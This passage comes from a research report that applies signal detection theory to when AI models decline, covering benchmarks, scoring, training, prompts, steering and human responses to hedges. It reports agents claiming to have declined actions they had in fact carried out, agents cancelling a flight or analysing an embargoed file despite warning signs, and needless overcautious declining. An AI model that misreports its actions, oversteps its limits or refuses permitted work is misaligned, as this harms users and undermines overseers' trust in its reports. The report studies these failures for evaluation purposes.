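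Meta-d' requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who painted this?" doesn't offer. Cacioli first used it for open questions but dropped it because, without such a choice, the ratio comes out near 1 almost regardless of how well the model assesses itself. The replacement measures the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence score removes. On trivia, this share was 30% for the base Llama and 15% for Gemma-2. All four models' confidence scores were least informative on science and technology, so a threshold chosen on mixed trivia could do worse there.

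The share also predicted how much each model would gain from declining. If the base Llama declined the half of the trivia questions with the lowest scores, its accuracy would rise from 48% to 74%. Gemma-2's would rise less, from 63% to 80%, but would still be higher. Across the four models, the ranking by this share matched the ranking by gain, while accuracy predicted the gain poorly. With four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The area under the ROC curve, a simpler measure, gives the same ranking and would have worked just as well here.

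### Agents that should decline a task

AgentAbstain, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, runs a similar test on larger models acting as agents. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one and decline the other. For example, the agent should decline when the user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a policy but the official register lists the 2025 version as approved. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs correct. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%.

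Asking the user for clarification counts as declining. A positive c again means a bias toward action. The last two columns of the table are calculated from d' and c.

| Model | d' | c | Flawed tasks declined | Sound tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 70% | 13% |
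| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 67% | 15% |
| GLM-5 | 1.44 | 0.35 | 64% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 74% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.33 | 0.36 | 62% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 55% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 52% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
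| GPT-5.1 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 66% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 48% | 15% |

Each d' has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, so small gaps between models mean little. Developers have also released newer models since the test.

DeepSeek V4 Pro declined fewer flawed tasks than V3.2, although it was about as good at telling flawed tasks from sound ones (d' went from 1.27 to 1.32). Its cut-off for declining was higher (c rose from 0.49 to 0.76) and, as expected, it also declined fewer sound tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards action could produce this pattern.

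From OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, detection (d') rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion (c) rose from 0.13 to 0.47. The newer model declined less than half as many sound tasks, but despite its better detection, it also declined slightly fewer flawed ones. If its criterion had stayed at 0.13, it would have declined about 78% of the flawed tasks instead of 66%.

All the estimates of c are above zero, which indicates a leaning toward action, though those for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 are too close to zero to be conclusive. Whether this leaning is a mistake depends on how common flawed tasks are. Half the tasks in AgentAbstain are flawed, and with that mix GPT-5.5's cut-off would be ideal at a penalty λ of about 0.4, meaning that wrongly carrying out a task did less than half as much harm as needlessly declining one. If only one task in ten were flawed, the same cut-off would be ideal at a λ of about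 3.9, so measuring a model's cut-off on the benchmark cannot show whether it suits a particular deployment.

The penalty should also be higher for actions that are hard to undo, but the models showed little sign of adjusting for this. On tasks they should have declined, they held back in 63% of responses when the task involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 62% when it only asked for information. However, Servajean and Servajean found that the three models they tested shifted their criterion when the prompt stated which answer was risky. Models may therefore respond better to stated stakes than to stakes they have to infer.

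The software around a model matters too. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own agent software to an open alternative, the share of flawed tasks it handled correctly rose from 79% to 92%, but the share of sound tasks it handled correctly fell from 76% to 70%. The service that ran the model also changed, so the agent software may not explain all of the difference.

AgentAbstain tests whether agents notice flaws deliberately built into their tasks. An agent that notices a contradictory booking request may still miss its own arithmetic errors, so these d' values are not directly comparable with those for factual errors.

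### Acting first and declining afterwards

A threshold is useful only if the assistant warns the user before the harm occurs. In one AgentAbstain task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and gave contradictory instructions for rebooking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a booking.

Overall, the agents properly declined 59.9% of the tasks they should have declined. In 19.7% of cases they went ahead without a warning, and in 17.8% they didn't act but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent took the action it should have declined and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about 10% and 9% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something. An evaluator who read only the final message would count these runs as successful warnings.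 Liu and colleagues caught most of them by also checking the agent's action log.

Some flaws became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received evidence of the flaw in a tool's output and continued anyway. In one case, GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed its contents for the user. A model that fails like this needs a different remedy from one that never opens the file.

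### A common scale for the criterion

AgentAbstain measures each criterion relative to its own mix of sound and flawed tasks. Dong and colleagues built FlipAct (October 2026) to measure criteria on the same scale for every model. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. In one group of questions, a room's moisture level is either −2 (very dry) or +3 (dangerously wet), and the normal level is 0. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier removes 3. The evidence score is how much closer the tool brings the room to normal. The humidifier scores +2 in the dry room, which it returns to 0, and −2 in the wet room, which it takes from 3 to 5. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

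A model's sensitivity is how steeply its share of "yes" answers rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which that share reaches 50%. The signs below are the reverse of the paper's, so a model reluctant to act has a negative criterion.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on 1,880 questions. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of −2.18 and +1.10. Without step-by-step reasoning, the test could measure the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of those were biased against acting. The models also responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative rather than to how strong it was. None answered "yes" reliably more often when the evidence was +3 than when it was +1, which would make it difficult to set a fine threshold using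 their answers.

Some models appeared reluctant to act partly because they were biased towards the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means "act". This bias accounted for most of the apparent caution in four models. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers corrected for it.

Most models leaned toward caution in FlipAct and toward action in AgentAbstain. The two benchmarks tested mostly different models, which may explain some of the difference, but the kind of test also matters. Models' criteria on FlipAct were almost uncorrelated with their criteria on When2Call, a test of when to use a software tool. Calling a model "overcautious" based on one benchmark could therefore be misleading.

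The earlier example of two small models with nearly equal accuracy but opposite tendencies also comes from When2Call. Gemma-2-9b, which calls tools too rarely, needs a higher criterion in this report's sense, and Phi-3.5-mini, which calls them too often, needs a lower one. Dong and colleagues tested whether they could move the criterion directly by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's own "yes" and "no" answers. Steering raised the share of questions on which gemma-2-9b called the tool from 24% to 29%, and its criterion from −0.78 to −0.59. For Mistral Small, the share rose from 37% to 55% and the criterion from −0.39 to +0.13. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in all five models they steered.

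Dong and colleagues had chosen steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that sensitivity stays the same. In a second, more convincing experiment, they trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, which moved the criterion toward action in all four without a significant change in sensitivity. On five outside benchmarks, the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.02. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act on a given benchmark and mostly fell in those that had been too ready to act. The largest drop was about ten percentage points, for Mistral Small on a benchmark where it already used the tool nearly every time it should.

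Sensitivity was harder to improve across benchmarks. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy on new FlipAct questions by 17 to 24 percentage points, but did not consistently improve the models' performance on other benchmarks.

### What the leaderboards count

Most public results for the newest models are single scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge across economically important subjects and counts declined questions separately from wrong answers. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule from the previous section with a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis reported that leading models scored slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 67.

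The published index and accuracy are enough to calculate how often a model was wrong. The remaining responses were declines or partly correct answers. The table also shows what the same responses would score with higher penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index (λ = 1) | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −91 | −276 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −29 | −149 |
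| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 31 | −29 |

At a penalty of 9, even Fable 5.2 scored −29 and would have done better by declining every question. It might have declined more often if the test had told it about such a penalty, so the score reflects its threshold for answering as well as its abilities. From Fable 5.1 to 5.2, the share of wrong answers halved while the "neither" column stayed at 9%, so the gain came from more right answers rather than from declining more.

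A model can also have the highest accuracy without having the highest index. On Artificial Analysis's board in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. Opus scored 26 and answered at most 56% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 30% incorrectly and held back, wholly or partly, on at least 14%. GPT-5.5 answered more readily here, just as it acted more readily in AgentAbstain.

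The board also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including declined questions. For Fable 5.2 this works out at about 57%. On an earlier board, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the best on this measure, at 1%, though it has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly all the questions it would get wrong, even if it also declines nearly all the ones it would get right.

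The totals aren't enough to tell these two cases apart or to calculate d' and c, because they don't include how many of the declined questions the model would have got right.

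## Ways of moving an assistant's threshold

A developer who wants an assistant to decline more or less often can change how tests score it, how training rewards it, its instructions, the software that filters its answers, or its internal activations. Each of these changes may move the criterion (c), the sensitivity (d') or both. Few of the studies below report either measure, but readers can often work out from their figures which one changed.

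### Scoring

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining is never the best reply under this scoring, whatever the model believes, because its best guess has some chance of earning the point. In this report's terms, the penalty and the threshold are both 0. A model that admits its doubts will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses, so developers who compete on such tests have a reason to prefer the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its grading guide may still put an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains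 an invented claim.

More training data will not remove the need to decline, because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This reverses the λ/(1+λ) rule by choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the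 American SAT.

Earlier tests penalised errors without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best under every hidden penalty, because each penalty favours a different threshold, but that one model could in principle be best at every stated target. They also want the targets added to established tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software fixes, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

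Adoption has been slow. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. In the abstract, they still describe accuracy as a dominant headline measure and note that hallucination tests rarely make the leaderboards. They now call their proposal "open rubric" evaluation. Artificial Analysis's index subtracts points for wrong answers, but it uses a single fixed penalty of 1. Stated penalties appear mostly in research experiments, including several described below.

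A new scoring rule changes what developers have reason to build, but not the criterion or sensitivity (d') of a finished model. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers, being able to detect its own errors doesn't raise a model's score, since it should guess anyway. With a penalty, developers benefit from improving d' as well as from moving the threshold.

### Training

Mohamadi and colleagues use the same kind of score as a training reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes rewarded replies more likely. Normally a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps the 0 for "I don't know" but gives −λ for a wrong answer.

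The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The researchers trained a separate copy for each penalty.

| Penalty λ in training | Wrong answers | Puzzles declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy ones, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% of easy ones, over 95% of hard ones |
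| 20 | None | All |

The copies with penalties from 1 to 10 clearly learned which puzzles to decline. If every copy would have got the same puzzles right as the λ = 0 copy had it answered them all, this ability, measured by d', was roughly 2.3 to 2.6 for the λ = 1 copy and at least 2.3 for the λ = 10 copy. The criterion fell from about 0.2 at λ = 1 to −0.4 or lower at λ = 10. So a larger penalty seems mainly to have moved the criterion, although training may also have changed the answers themselves.

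This control can fail, as it did when the copy trained with λ = 20 got stuck declining every puzzle. Declining everything scores 0, but a much better policy was possible, since the λ = 10 copy averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20. The λ = 10 copy nearly got stuck in the same way. Early in training it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, and it took a couple of hundred more steps to start answering them again.

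The competition mathematics results described earlier followed the same pattern less sharply. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and report that the trade-off carried over to MedQA, another set they had not trained the models on. This is encouraging for using a high penalty in medicine. But both sets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, which resemble each other more than they resemble a worried person's message about painkillers.

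A deployer would prefer one model with an adjustable penalty to a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on the mathematics problems by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. The model declined more when the stated penalty was higher, but its decline rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall.

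Models with different thresholds can also be chained, so that when the most cautious one declines, the software passes the question to the next. On the mathematics problems, a chain running from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 attempts by the λ = 0 model. The chain got 10.0% wrong, though, because the last model answers almost anything. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and declined the rest.

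Repeating a question until the model answers also lowers its threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with the λ = 1 model on the logic puzzles, asking each question up to 64 times. Declines fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers rose too. A user who keeps pressing "try again" after a decline does the same thing, so a threshold that works for single questions may be too low for persistent users.

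### Instructions

Writing a new instruction is much cheaper than training a new model, but the evidence on whether it works looks contradictory. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100, and let them decline to answer. The models answered nearly everything at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so a rise in confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 acted consistently with its stated confidence in only 12% of cases.

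Mohamadi and colleagues found the same with 11 leading models on questions about school mathematics, medicine and science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty was 100 and their error rates were above 10%. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that requests the model's confidence, states the points for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The usual version gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, which makes 70% the best threshold. Whenever a model declined, the researchers made it guess anyway to see which declines were needless.

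PopQA is a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and the error rate fell to 36%. A plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain cut the error rate further, to 22%, but the model then answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

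Zong and colleagues also varied the announced points one at a time. The table adds the threshold that each set of points implies, along with d' and c. (The first row's rates match their results for the prompt without the five principles.)

| Points for right / wrong / declining | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% | 1.23 | 0.66 |
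| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% | 1.22 | −0.15 |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 barely changed how often GPT-5 mini declined, just as Wang and colleagues found, though it should have made the model decline almost everything. Multiplying the reward for declining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still fell short of the best policy. It answered about 43% of the questions when declining was worth 40 times as much as being right. In other tests, even a penalty of 1 made GPT-5 mini decline more than no penalty did. The model seems to have treated errors as bad and declining as good without calculating a threshold from the numbers.

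Sensitivity stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 throughout, so the points moved only the criterion. The principles apparently also moved only the criterion for this model. With them, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, which gives a d' of 1.22 and a c of 0.26. Zong and colleagues read the change as better targeting because their summary measure, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, rose from 0.38 to 0.44. But that measure also rises when the criterion moves closer to the midpoint between the two curves. Asking for confidence probably did improve sensitivity, since d' was only about 1.0 without it.

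The full prompt helped a weaker model more. Zong and colleagues compared it with ranking answers by stated confidence and declining the same number of questions. The prompt gave a higher d' than the ranking for Llama-3-8B (1.34 against 0.70) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (1.17 against 0.98), but a slightly lower one for GPT-5 mini (1.22 against 1.34). Instructions can therefore improve a model's choice of which questions to decline, though the improvement may depend on how badly it chose before.

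Another option is to state the threshold directly, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They told it to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to choose a fifth option, to ask an all-knowing model for advice. As they raised T, GPT-4o declined more often and its remaining answers became more accurate.

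It did not treat T as a literal percentage, however. According to the model they fitted to its choices, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when

T = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both T and confidence in percent. To get a real threshold of 80%, a developer would have to ask for about 46%. Asking for 80% would produce a threshold of nearly 99%. The other models had different scales, and Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to GPT-4o's prompt at all. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of it. Thirteen of these made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions when the stated threshold was 100%, and they used the one that worked best.

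General advice to be careful can do more harm than good. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it declined 57% of the questions, all of which were answerable. Right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. If its underlying answers stayed the same, GPT-4o lost about 34 right answers for every 23 errors it avoided, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. On the same assumption, its d', which measures how well it separated the questions it would have got wrong from those it would have got right, was only 0.26.

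Gupta and Tanwisuth studied safety refusals, where the signal is an unsafe request. They tested instructions that named a behaviour, such as answering directly, asking for clarification or refusing. The kind of instruction accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion, c, that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d'. The average c was 0.30 with instructions to refuse and 0.55 with instructions to answer, and all 13 models had a lower c when told to refuse. For a model with a d' of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also made models readier to refuse, without reliably improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the researchers tested the three proprietary models on only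 28 to 30 requests each.

One explanation that may fit these results is that models respond to direct instructions and to being told that declining is worth something, but rarely work out a threshold from the size of a penalty. A developer can calculate the threshold and put it in the prompt, but will still need to test the wording on each model, because the model's actual threshold may have little relation to the stated number. The experiments on stated penalties used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at the calculation.

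### Rules outside the model

Software around the model can apply the threshold instead. The model always produces an answer and a confidence estimate, and the software shows the answer only if the confidence is high enough. Wang and colleagues improved results this way by applying the λ/(1+λ) rule to the models' stated confidence. The largest gain was for GPT-5 nano, whose score rose from −0.69 to almost exactly 0. Its average confidence was only 51%, so the rule probably made it decline nearly everything.

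That rule needs accurate probabilities. A deployer who only wants to limit the error rate among delivered answers needs a confidence score that ranks answers well. The simplest way to set the cut-off is to run the model on questions with known answers and pick the lowest confidence that keeps the error rate within the limit. But that cut-off may have met the limit by luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) tested two methods that ignored this uncertainty. With a limit of 15%, they exceeded the limit on new questions in 61% to 93% of trials.

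In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) add a safety margin. Their method, CIC, calculates an upper bound on the true error rate for each possible cut-off, then chooses the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the limit. *COIN* (2025) had already used the same kind of bound.

Suppose a deployer wants at most 10% of delivered answers to be wrong, and wants to be 95% sure of this. With one cut-off chosen in advance, the software would deliver 600 of the held-out answers, 42 of them wrong, an error rate of 7%. A simple bound due to Hoeffding adds a margin that depends only on the number of answers, n, and the accepted chance of failure, δ:

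42/600 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = 7% + √(ln 20 / 1,200) = 12.0%

This is over the limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it uses the exact probabilities of getting 42 or fewer errors in 600 answers. If the true error rate were 9.0%, there would be only a 5% chance of so few errors, so the bound is 9.0% and the cut-off passes.

If the deployer had compared 20 cut-offs, any one of them could have passed by luck. The strict version of the method therefore divides the 5% chance of failure among the 20, which raises the Clopper–Pearson bound for this cut-off to about 10.4%, so it fails. A higher cut-off that let through 500 answers, 25 of them wrong, would have a bound of about 8.4% and would pass.

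Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on older open models by repeatedly splitting a set of common-sense questions into a held-out half and a test half. These are some results with a limit of 10% and the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Questions answered with CIC | Error rate with CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
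| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

CIC found no acceptable cut-off in 66 of 100 splits for Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong. The method sets only the cut-off, so it cannot make up for a poor model or a poor confidence score.

The guarantee limits only the chance that CIC will choose a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the limit, and finding no cut-off counts as a success. When CIC rarely finds a cut-off, the ones it does find may have passed by chance. With a limit of 5%, it found a cut-off for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. The experiments also left out the correction for comparing many cut-offs.

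A more serious problem is that the bound holds only if users' questions resemble the held-out ones. In the example above, suppose that 500 of the 600 delivered answers were about general knowledge, with 20 errors (4%), and 100 were about medicines, with 22 errors (22%). If half of the answers delivered to real users are about medicines, 13% of them will be wrong, which is above both the 10% limit and the 9.0% upper bound. For users who ask only about medicines, the error rate will be 22%. The deployer would not notice this unless somebody kept marking new answers. The deployer could set a separate cut-off for each subject, but would then need enough marked questions in each.

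The bound applies to whatever is marked as an error, so the marking method matters too. On trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou marked an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. An answer that matched the reference except for a wrong date might be marked right.

Conformal abstention is a related approach based on conformal prediction, which uses a held-out set to build a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Versions for assistants use the held-out set to decide when to decline, and they rely on the same assumption about users' questions. They can differ in how much caution they add, which affects how many questions the assistant answers. With the method proposed in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, for example, the assistant answered about 7 percentage points more questions than with an exact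 bound, while keeping average errors within the limit.

### Changes inside the model

Changing a model's activations as it runs is a more direct way to make it decline more or less often. The FlipAct experiments steered tool use this way, and Kumaran and colleagues tried it on the choice between answering and declining. They took 25 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in its activations between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions.

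Without steering, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Only the activations changed, so the experiment is good evidence that something in their pattern causes the model to decline.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them, so the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. Steering moved the criterion a long way, but Gemma's d' works out at only about 0.2, which means it could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a better signal in Gemma's activations just before it answered, but these predicted correctness with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.59, slightly worse than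 the 0.62 from its ordinary confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect on declining to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule for using it. This division is less clear than it sounds, because they measured the change in confidence as a shift in probability from the "decline" option to the real answers, which is nearly the same as measuring whether the model declined. In signal detection theory, raising confidence equally on every question also has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

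Other research has found internal signals that models do not fully use. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on answerable questions and on questions that could not be answered, for example because a necessary document was missing. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average area under the curve of 0.81, but the tendency to answer was stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

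The researchers traced this preference to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. Making the answering components ten times as strong almost eliminated needless declines, but making the declining components even 1,000 times as strong barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered.

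Reading these components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on their activations to decide when the model should decline. Compared with the model's own preference, the classifier made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless declines by a factor of 2.5. A better-placed cut-off may explain part of this improvement, but both gains are large enough to suggest that sensitivity also rose. However, the classifier learned from questions marked as answerable or unanswerable, so it may detect a missing document but not a date that the model has recalled wrongly.

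## What readers do with a hedged answer

A hedge is worth giving only if it cuts harm by a larger proportion than it cuts value. One way to test this is to compare how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without the hedge. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of right answers from 90% to 81% and of wrong answers from 60% to 30%. If an answer helps or harms only the people who act on it, this hedge keeps 90% of the value and 50% of the harm, so it passes. The test slightly overrates hedges because it ignores the time people spend checking.

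### Adding a probability to a weather warning

Weather researchers have tested a similar idea. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid that often gave false alarms. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail and reports results for 354 students, who each made decisions for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 of imaginary money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

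The aid advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At each threshold, some people saw only the advice and others also saw the chance of freezing. A control group saw only the forecast temperature. Freezing temperatures occurred on 18 of the 60 nights. The costs below are averages per night, calculated from the chance of freezing rather than from whether it froze.

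| Aid advises salt at | Nights with advice to salt | Freezes missed | False alarm ratio | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 0 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 2 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 6 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 11 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

At every threshold, the group that saw only the advice lost more than the $1,000 a night it would have cost to salt every night. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change the quality of people's decisions or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the 20% aid improved both and cut the nightly cost from $1,050 to $991. Following that aid perfectly would have cost $920, so adding the probability closed almost half of the gap. One likely reason is that when people can see that the chance of freezing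 was 25%, advice to salt doesn't look like a mistake if the night stays warm.

The false alarm ratios in this experiment cover a narrow range. The forecasts distinguished freezing nights from other nights only weakly (d' was about 0.6 or 0.7 at the three higher thresholds), so the aid could not avoid many false alarms without also missing many freezes. We can therefore infer little from these results about how people would treat an aid that is rarely wrong.

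Seeing a probability can also lead people to take too few precautions. In earlier experiments with a similar task, salting the roads was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. LeClerc found that when the chance was between about 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only a forecast temperature.

The US National Weather Service issues tornado warnings by drawing a polygon around the threatened area, which shows residents whether they are inside it but not how likely a tornado is. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the plain polygon with five formats that added probabilities, two with colours and three with numbers alone. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more, but the colours led to several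 misunderstandings.

Whether probabilities improved decisions depended on where the researchers drew the boundary. With a boundary at a 10% chance, people who saw probabilities made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high, but fewer where it was low. With a boundary at about 30%, their decisions were better overall. In separate interviews, people with experience of tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at 10% but would look for more information and share it. A good hedge should prompt a similar response, such as calling a pharmacist, which takes little effort and falls between acting on an answer and ignoring it.

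People misread the plain polygon too. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) reviews studies in which people took the centre of the polygon to be the most dangerous place, although the edge nearest the tornado is more dangerous. In Fields's own experiment, 347 people saw three simulated warnings, either plain or probabilistic. Those who saw the plain version rated a tornado as more likely and more severe, and were more willing to take shelter. This doesn't show that the plain version works better, because a probabilistic map should reassure people far from the storm. Fields suggests that the probabilistic map raises the perceived threat close to the tornado and lowers it farther away.

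### The confidence readers infer from an answer

Readers also judge how confident an assistant is when it expresses no doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.78 (a d' of about 1), compared with 0.59 or 0.60 (a d' of about 0.3) for the readers' estimates. Readers therefore did not get most of the information about likely errors that the token probabilities contained.

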